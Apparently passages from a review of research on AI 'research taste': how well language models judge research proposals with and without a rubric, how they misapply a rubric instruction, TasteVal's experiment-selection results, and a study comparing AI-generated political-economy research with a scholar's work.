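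Baig and colleagues also tested whether it helps to show models the rubric the researchers used. It was holistic, explaining the scale from 1 to 5 rather than listing yes-or-no criteria.

| Model | Without the rubric | With the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% |

All five models scored higher with it, but each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. Adding examples of the researchers' preferences brought Kimi K3 to 66% but lowered Opus 5 to 41%. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked, which would not help them judge a new kind of proposal.

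The models also ignored an instruction in the rubric not to focus on how well a proposal answers the question that prompted it. When both proposals in a pair were written for the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied on how well they answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Removing the question raised accuracy on the same-question pairs by 17 points, although there were only 18 of them. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs from different questions, so some of its gap to the researchers comes from misapplying the rubric's instruction.

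Models look much better when they are scored by experimental results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight unpublished problems in AI research. The model designs one experiment after another, a fixed coding agent runs them, and the final result on the problem measures the quality of the model's choices. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The gap between this result and the TASTE results isn't due only to scoring, because Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in the TASTE results and the task is different.

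TasteVal does not need a rubric because somebody has already chosen the problem and a measure of success. Choosing the problem is harder to score, and models seem weaker at it. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI-generated research in political economy with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but seldom came up with better questions.
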